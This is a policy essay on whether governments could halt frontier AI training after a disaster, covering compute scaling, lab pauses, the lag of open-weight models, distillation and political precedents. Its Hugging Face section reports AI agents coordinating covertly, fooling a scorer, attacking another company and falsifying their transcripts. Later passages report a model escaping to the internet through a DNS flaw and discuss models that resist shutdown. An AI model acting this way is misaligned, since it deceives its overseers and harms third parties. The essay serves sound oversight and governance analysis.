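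A longer freeze would have a bigger effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that, if the trend continues, the largest runs in 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's. By the same equation, that growth alone would produce more than twice the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that methods help more in larger runs, a freeze would prevent even more improvement.

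The argument against a halt is that it may only delay progress. Suppose governments forbid larger runs for two years while chip factories keep working and researchers keep improving their methods. When the ban ends, a lab could go directly to a run 25 times as large as its last one, using the improved methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, this would be equivalent to increasing compute 225-fold with the old methods. Progress that would otherwise have been spread over two years would arrive in a few months, leaving society less time to adjust and safety researchers no intermediate models to study.

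That jump would mostly return AI to its earlier trend. In the example, progress during the halt comes to about 0.6 units and the larger run then adds about 0.54, for a total of 1.14, compared with about 1.1 from two years of normal progress. The world would still have had less capable AI for most of the two years, and the main drawback would be how suddenly AI improved afterward.

The rebound might also be smaller. A long ban would make the largest clusters a much worse investment, so companies might buy fewer chips. Labs would lose practice at running enormous training jobs, which often fail in ways that only appear at full size. But customers would still want inference, so chip production probably wouldn't collapse, and some states might buy more chips if they expected the ban to end.

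Governments could reduce the danger of a jump by raising the cap in steps instead of lifting it all at once. A lab might then have to train and test a model three times as large as its last one before training anything larger. This would work only if governments decided on it before the halt ended, because labs would press hardest for permission to use their idle chips at that point.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

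On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a small voluntary version of a halt. Its CEO, Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The essay was a sequel to one from September in which he had called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

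Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a general halt to AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled how long the delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate is only two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day of delay, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

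The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic is delaying one run while its other research and development continues. Its researchers can keep testing new methods in smaller experiments, so a run that starts in January should be better than one that started in November. The chips set aside for the run can be used for other work in the meantime, such as post-training. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

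Other ways of slowing down might do more. Amodei proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland reports that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. The longer wait would delay it by about two months.

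Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of results come from the same model of how AI research speeds up, so they don't confirm each other.

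The equation from Ho and colleagues suggests that a year without growth in the size of training runs would set the field back by about five or six months of progress, with a plausible range of roughly one to ten. This assumes that labs could keep training new models at the old size, so a ban on all pre-training might set the field back further. Scaling up the result for Anthropic would underestimate the effect of a general halt, since at that rate a year without large runs would postpone dangerous capabilities by only about three weeks.

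A general halt would differ from Anthropic's in two main ways. It would apply to every lab, so none could use the time to overtake the others or supply them with a stronger model to copy. It would also last longer. A lab can easily find six weeks of useful work to do with its existing models. After a year or two, it may have made the easiest improvements to an aging model, and the lack of a larger one would start to slow its progress.

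A halt would have more effect if it covered research too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AI systems above a given level of capability appear, not by when particular training runs take place. Lifland therefore wants to pause all AI research and development, and would rather limit the compute that labs use for research than block a model once it reaches a certain level of capability. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would also restrict research. Restrictions on research would be much harder to enforce than a halt on the largest training runs, because research can go on in thousands of small experiments that look like ordinary computing.

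## What could a training restriction do about models already released?

A halt on training, even one that also covered research, would leave every finished model usable. If a lab keeps a model's weights on its own servers, a government can order the lab to switch the model off. Once the public has the weights, no single company can switch the model off, so the government would have to control inference wherever suitable chips exist.

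### Why governments can't take weights back

Anyone can copy even the largest open-weight models. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, total 1.56 terabytes, according to Yotta Labs (2026). They would take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second and would fit on a portable drive.

Running K3 takes few chips, though the number depends on the user. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the cloud company Vast.ai, says one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips is enough. Yotta Labs reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, which probably suits a company serving many customers at once. An attacker could use the smaller setup and accept slower answers.

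Even the strict agreement that Scher and colleagues propose might not cover such a setup, because its size limit is based on speed and K3 mainly needs memory. Six B300s are about as fast as 15 H100s, just under the limit of 16, and have roughly 1.7 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights. A limit on memory would close this gap. Barnett mentions one as a possible response to training spread over small clusters.

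Untracked chips are also a much bigger problem for inference than for training. The untracked 1% of the world's AI compute could do almost seven of the example training runs, or it could run about 3,000 copies of K3, even if each copy took 64 H100s.

Deleting a model doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Inspectors can watch a lab wipe a disk, but the lab may have another copy they don't know about. Barnett points out that even tamper-proof logs of the training run would leave doubt, because someone might recover the weights through a side channel, a physical trace such as a chip's power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. He therefore thinks that once a lab has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at least monitor its inference. Monitoring would still fail if someone had copied the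 weights before it began.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Moonshot released the weights of an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Other recent open-weight models include Large 4, from the French company Mistral, and Amazon's Ergo.

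How close these models are to the frontier depends on the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. That is ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). But EconoTimes reports that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Intelligence Index, a broader measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

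Researchers usually measure such gaps by how long ago the best closed model matched the open model's current level. For example, Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 20, 2026, a score of 151.6 on its general capabilities index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from November 18, 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind.

Epoch AI's main estimate is that open models were an average of four months behind closed ones between January and May 2026. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average would be six months.

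The newest estimates, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177 days behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the shorter estimates probably understate the gap. CAISI, the US government's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

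Hacking ability matters more here than general ability because it could contribute directly to a disaster. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated attack. For most of 2025, open-weight models had been 6–10 months behind closed ones. Barry later estimated the lag at 6–7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

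The table applies these lags to an imaginary closed model released on January 1, 2027.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag | When an open-weight model would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, for K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days | Early April 2027 |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | May or July |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months | May to August |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months | July to August |
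| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | General | 8 months | September |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8–10 months | September to November |

Governments would have less time than this after a disaster, because the lag starts when the closed model is released. If the lag was six months and an attacker used the model three months after its release, governments would have three months left. That is enough time for an emergency order like the one in the July FRONTIER Act. Most of the SAFE AI Act's other powers would not take effect for 18 months, and by then open-weight models would probably have surpassed the one that caused the disaster. Labs also hold some models back for months before release, which gives a government more time if it knows about them.

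### Distillation and the defenses against it

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps open-weight developers follow so closely. Training a model the size of Reflection AI's Beam on a million answers of 10,000 tokens each (10 billion tokens in total) would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the compute for Beam's pre-training. But the developer needs a fairly capable model to start with, so distillation doesn't remove the need for a large training run.

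Closed labs forbid competitors from distilling their models in their terms of use and try to make it harder. When OpenAI previewed its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. But DeepSeek roughly matched o1 within about four months (Adler 2025, *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*). In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A lab can close such accounts but can't recover the answers already collected. An emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act could cover distilled models too, but it would be hard to enforce abroad.

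Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was much worse at hacking than the newest closed models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so their answers may give a developer little to copy.

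Any such protection may not last long. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81% three months later. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data to make the open release safer. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, so removing it made only a modest difference.

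### A disaster caused by a closed model

Suppose an AI model that only its developer runs carries out a cyberattack that kills thousands of people. A halt on training would stop the developer, and any rivals it covered, from building a stronger model. It would not stop the model that caused the disaster, so the government would also have to order the developer to shut that model down, including for its own staff.

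Controlling inference is most practical in this case, because the government would only have to deal with one developer and perhaps a few cloud companies, at data centers it could find. It would have to secure the weights, inspect the developer's computers and check what its chips were running. It could probably satisfy itself that the model was no longer in ordinary use, though it couldn't prove to China that no copy remained.

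A halt would help most in this case because the public would not yet have the dangerous ability. But if open-weight developers kept training, they might reach the same ability within months, and the government would face a much harder problem.

### A disaster caused by an open-weight model

If the model's weights were already public, a halt on training would prevent stronger versions but leave thousands of copies in circulation. An order to the developer would do very little about those copies. AISI notes that after an open release, a developer can never again monitor the model's users or withdraw it, and that users can strip out its safeguards.

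A government could quickly tell Hugging Face and similar sites to take down a released model's files, and tell cloud companies to refuse to run it. This would stop many casual users, but not someone who had already downloaded the weights and owned a suitable server. Barnett thinks that to stop that person, governments would have to bring even small clusters into monitored sites, then detect forbidden uses or verify that the chips ran only approved models. He thinks this might prove prohibitively difficult.

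Controlling inference could also become harder with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. If that continued, governments would eventually have to control inference on home computers too. Developers have to train those small models, but the training runs are much harder to find than frontier runs.

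Taking open models away would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than organizations such as hospitals can.

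Recent work by Epoch AI gives the critic some support. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. After a disaster involving an open-weight model, governments could not expect to remove the model, so they would still have to rely heavily on defenses such as faster software updates and screening of DNA orders.

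A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be worse still. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and shutting down the internet's infrastructure. He thinks even these might not work.

### A disaster caused by stolen weights

Theft could turn a closed model into something close to an open one, though not always immediately. A foreign intelligence agency would probably keep stolen weights secret and run them in its own data centers. A criminal group might sell them or post them online.

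The first few days could matter a great deal. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further while only a limited group has them, although they could not be sure they had found every copy. Police could seize servers, and cloud companies could search for customers running the model. But they may have little time. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop them from spreading.

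If a model's weights were stolen, a halt on training would give labs time to improve their security before they created more valuable weights. It would not affect the stolen copy, which a thief with enough chips could train further. If the thief was a state, controlling inference would require inspecting its data centers, including military ones, and the state would have strong reasons to refuse. Good security before the theft would therefore do more than any restriction afterward.

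### Can a halt limit what eventually becomes public?

The best reply to these problems is that an open-weight model must be trained before anyone can download it. If more capable models still need large training runs, stopping those runs limits how capable the models in circulation can become. Existing models would remain dangerous, but society would have more time to adapt to them before stronger ones appeared.

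A training halt can do this only if it binds open-weight developers, and the thresholds in most American laws are probably too high for that. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, about 1% of its estimate for Grok 4. K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on the general index. K3.1 Pro is much larger, but by the usual rule of thumb its pre-training would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly seven times as many as Beam's pre-training used. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore stop the leading closed labs while open-weight developers legally caught up with them.

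A ban above 10²⁵ FLOP would be much more likely to cover a model like K3.1 Pro, whose pre-training would pass that threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. The ban would also have to count further training of existing weights. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training, so its large gain in hacking ability required no new pre-training run. Anyone with enough chips can train the published weights further.

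Open-weight developers would probably slow down as they approached the level of the last closed models released before the halt, because they would have no stronger ones to distill. That level would matter more than exactly how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, since the public would have models roughly that capable within a year.

Governments could instead let training continue but forbid developers to publish the weights of dangerous models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews did not cover open models. A ban would do little to prevent the theft of weights, or their publication by developers in countries that didn't adopt it.

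## Would governments restrict training after a disaster?

A government with the power to halt training may still choose not to. People who study AI risk were arguing about this years before any serious incident, mostly by asking which past disaster an AI disaster would resemble.

### Three Mile Island or COVID-19

lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted a harsh response. Others had reasoned that COVID-19 killed millions of people and governments still did little to prevent the next pandemic, so they would do little after an AI disaster either. lc, who writes under a pseudonym, thought Three Mile Island was a better guide. That accident killed nobody for certain, but in lc's view it let opponents of nuclear power win rules that made new American reactors uneconomic.

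lc argued that the difference arises because people see a pandemic as a natural event but can blame a reactor's owner for an accident. If the public could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, lc expected AI research to nearly shut down and the government to respond as it did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with new agencies, bigger budgets and some serious mistakes. lc's history is too simple, because utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident, but the point about blame doesn't depend on that history.

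Several readers doubted that blame would be so clear. Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with some experts blaming an AI that hacked the controls and others blaming terrorists, human hackers or an accident. A year later in his scenario, the evidence points to an AI, but the explosion is no longer news and nobody knows which AI it was. Another reader noted that nuclear regulation had left the military alone, so a government might stop the public from buying AI chips while the labs carried on. Rob Bensinger thought a disaster could delay advanced AI or speed it up, and called the post's title too confident.

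Four months later, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in detail from COVID-19 in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022). In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. He argued that if the world couldn't agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic, it wouldn't manage to restrict AI. Restricting AI would be much harder because it has enormous commercial interests behind it, while only a few researchers wanted the virus experiments. By late 2022 there was no ban, and the US government was still funding such work.

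That evidence is weaker now because the US government barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in July 2026. But the permanent policy came more than six years after the pandemic began and doesn't forbid privately funded work. During a similar delay in AI, developers could train many generations of models.

The replies to Soares mostly questioned how much one failure proves. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out that governments can fail at an easy problem and succeed at a harder one. Others suggested nuclear weapons as an example of such a success, because far fewer countries have them than could have built them. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the philosopher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. That fits the restriction on embryo editing, but it is discouraging for efforts to restrict AI.

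Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a 75% chance that at least one warning shot would happen, a 50% chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan ready, and a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to get it carried out. Multiplied together, these give about 13%. He gave the plan only a 5% chance of making the difference between catastrophe and a good future, which lowered the total to 0.66%. These were quick guesses, but Lifland clearly thought a response was more likely to happen than to be enough.

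### How a disaster could speed AI up

A disaster could also persuade governments that they need more advanced AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. The labs might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the labs might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

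Yudkowsky and Soares expect this partly because they think a superintelligent AI would leave no survivors to learn from its attack. Any disaster that people could learn from would therefore involve a weaker AI, and the response might not address superintelligence at all. They allow that politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a smaller AI disaster as an opportunity to do so, but only if they had prepared for it. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks this way, although Iraq had little to do with them.

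AI incidents have already led to some calls for more AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying operation, and argued that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defense. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for open models without restrictions after OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July 2026, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). One reason was that closed American models had refused to help his staff analyze the attack.

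### The Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face attack is the closest thing so far to a test of the 2022 predictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On July 8, OpenAI began a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

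OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but the agents shared a server that supplied software packages. One agent found that it could leave messages there by creating folders. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so submitting the calculated flags would have worked. Instead, the agents organized projects to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some also learned to disguise their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators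 examined recorded at least one false command in place of the real one.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. This was too much to read without help, so they used AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did not examine earlier incidents or OpenAI's handling of the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the attacking agents stopped running. OpenAI had probably ended their tests without realizing what the agents were doing.

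In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one. The agents involved were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. Later agents might hide much better, and an AI company might also conceal what it found.

### What governments did

In its first public response, the White House said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing. Representative Jay Obernolte concluded, more mildly, that the federal body that tests AI models needed adequate resources, according to Whitford (2026), *Hugging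 Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*. Public Citizen published an open letter, *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), urging Congress to investigate the attack and consider stronger laws.

None of this produced a new federal law in the following months. Seven weeks after the disclosure, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Congress had not even decided how labs should report such incidents, and that the states' reporting laws did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face. By early December, members of Congress had proposed several bills with emergency powers, but Congress had passed none. By comparison, the Patriot Act became law 45 days after September 11.

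California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The suit could be expensive for OpenAI, but it had not stopped any training by early December.

No government is publicly known to have ordered a lab to stop training, before or after the attack. In June, the US government took its most forceful action of the year by imposing export controls on two finished models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn and Forlini report that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the attack. After talks about Sol's safeguards, OpenAI released it widely on July 9, the day after the agents set up their message board. The government had focused on public release while the danger was developing inside the lab.

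President Trump showed little interest in a general slowdown. In late September he agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

### OpenAI's pauses

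OpenAI itself stopped some training twice. On August 18, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

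OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused any development for safety reasons (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI's policy already committed it to pausing if a model reached the critical level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although the attack had made them more urgent. The attack may therefore have sped up a pause that Astra would have required anyway.

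The second pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A research model had gained limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) explains that experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The public learned of the pause after it had begun, as OpenAI was disclosing that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Training resumed without live internet access.

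OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects all the company's research workloads that run models and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. Because reinforcement learning depends on this output, the system can interrupt it quickly. The 35-second figure may not apply to pre-training, which doesn't depend on such output.

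These pauses fit a prediction by the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah. In their replies to Soares, both expected a warning shot to matter mainly through its effect on the labs. The pauses also make it harder for a lab to argue that a short halt is impractical, since OpenAI paused twice within about three months and kept serving customers.

But OpenAI chose what to stop and when to resume, and no rival had to stop with it. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that led OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its six-week delay in November was also voluntary. Fortune reports that critics asked why OpenAI had not paused training as soon as it discovered what its agents had done. A voluntary pause may make a mandatory one less likely, because officials can say the company is already dealing with the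 problem.

### Voters and elections

Polls have found broad support for slower AI development since well before the attack. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that meant slower development.

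These poll answers are weak evidence of what voters would demand after a disaster. A disaster would probably increase support for restrictions, but neither poll asked people whether they would give up a product they use or accept a fall in the value of their pension. Many people also support a policy in a poll but vote on other issues.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. According to the AI policy publication Transformer, AI decided few races, but the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favored AI safety did well. The new Congress may therefore be more willing to pass an AI law, though President Trump could veto it. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), written just before the election, doubted that the boldest proposals would pass but suggested that some might become loyalty tests in the 2028 Democratic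 presidential primary.

### Why the break-in is a weak test

The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did not interrupt anything that most people depend on, so it was a warning shot rather than an AI disaster. The fact that no halt followed is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if thousands of people had died. In 2022, Bucky, one of the readers who replied to lc, expected strong regulation after a large disaster but not after a small one.

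The lack of deaths can't be the whole explanation, though. Three Mile Island killed no one at the time either, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had reactors shut within weeks, because it already licensed them. No American official had comparable power over AI training in July 2026. If Congress created such a power before a disaster, officials would be much more likely to use it than to improvise a halt from older laws.

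Small incidents could also weaken a later response, because people may get used to them. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that each new escape attempt by an AI will seem like an old story by the time it happens. By late September, according to Condon, several other AI companies had disclosed that their models had acted outside their instructions. But repeated incidents could build support for a law even if none of them is enough alone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Kahn and Forlini, thinks the Hugging Face attack added to the alarm that Anthropic's Mythos model had caused among American officials a few months earlier.

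### What would make a halt more or less likely

Governments would be most likely to restrict training if the disaster could be clearly traced to a lab's AI. Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. An AI-assisted pandemic would be much harder to trace, since the virus might show no sign that anyone had used AI to design it. The developer might have deleted the attacker's conversations with the AI, or never had them if the attacker used an open-weight model. A cyberattack on a power grid might leave better evidence, but if a hostile country launched it, people would probably blame that country instead of the lab.

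More deaths would increase the pressure to act, but how people die matters too. COVID-19 killed far more Americans than the September 11 attacks, but the attacks led to much more drastic security measures. One reply to lc suggested that people react most strongly to sudden, unexpected deaths that could happen to anyone. An AI disaster that killed several thousand people in one day might therefore lead to a stronger response than one that killed more people over several years.

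Aviation shows how governments have treated a valuable industry after sudden deaths. On September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered all civilian aircraft in the United States to land, and airlines began flying again two days later. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded that model but let other airliners keep flying. They acted only after the second crash. The United States grounded the plane later than China and Europe did, and kept it grounded for 20 months. If governments treated AI similarly, they might stop all frontier training for a few days or weeks, then keep only the model or lab responsible shut down for longer.

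Economic dependence makes a long halt less likely. Barnett points out that investors have paid for new data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and that people may come to rely on AI both at work and as a companion. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Soares' post, Yudkowsky contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which never produced "streams of gold" for their owners. A ban on training alone would be easier to accept because existing products could stay in use, but investors who had bet on better ones would still lose a lot of money.

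AI companies would have strong reasons to oppose a halt and more money than most industries to spend on lobbying. Barnett adds that the companies' leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they could use their own models to influence public opinion. He cites one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. But the companies don't oppose every rule. OpenAI says it wants Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and it has supported four California bills. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower development. A lab that had paused alone might welcome an order that stopped its competitors too.

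Military rivalry may be the most lasting obstacle to a halt. Trump gave the American lead over China as his reason for not slowing down, and a president who thought the lead was smaller could make the same argument more urgently. National security officials who worry about AI hacking might still want to restrict private labs. Kahn and Forlini report that the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA were both worried about the hacking abilities of recent models. But officials with that worry would probably want the same abilities for their own agencies.

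### Reasons to decline on the merits

A government could also decide that a halt would do more harm than good. The most direct harm would be the delay of benefits such as new medicines. Suppose, for illustration, that more advanced AI would save a million lives a year and that a halt would delay it by six months. The halt would then result in 500,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. To be worthwhile, a halt meant to prevent a disaster that would kill 50 million people would have to reduce the chance of that disaster by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks the danger is far smaller than that would reasonably oppose the halt, whereas someone who fears human extinction would readily accept the delay. A halt that only postponed the disaster by six months, without making it less likely, would be much harder to justify.

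A training restriction might also be the wrong remedy. Better isolation between OpenAI's agents might have prevented the Hugging Face attack without slowing AI development nearly as much. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, prefers to regulate AI through existing laws in each industry. But he finds security rules for training the least controversial of the current proposals, and considers short delays for safety testing reasonable. He objects to a ban on AI that improves itself mainly because nobody has defined it clearly. For example, it is unclear whether the ban would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training program.

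Laws written in a crisis could also block useful safety work. One commenter on lc's post expected Congress to ban or require things based on what made sense to Congress, which might accidentally outlaw some of the best ways to make AI safe. Researchers who followed the law might also stop thinking about whether their work was dangerous.

Another problem with licensing is that it would concentrate power in whoever held the licenses and whoever granted them. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would keep out competitors. Even a temporary halt could keep competitors out, since labs with strong models could keep selling them while nobody could legally train a better one. The lab responsible for the disaster might benefit too, unless the government also shut down its existing models. Officials would gain the power to decide which companies could catch up.

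Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford quoted by Kahn and Forlini, expects governments to restrict open models with strong hacking abilities. He argues that governments would then have to help defend the organizations that had relied on those models, possibly by building and providing advanced defensive AI.
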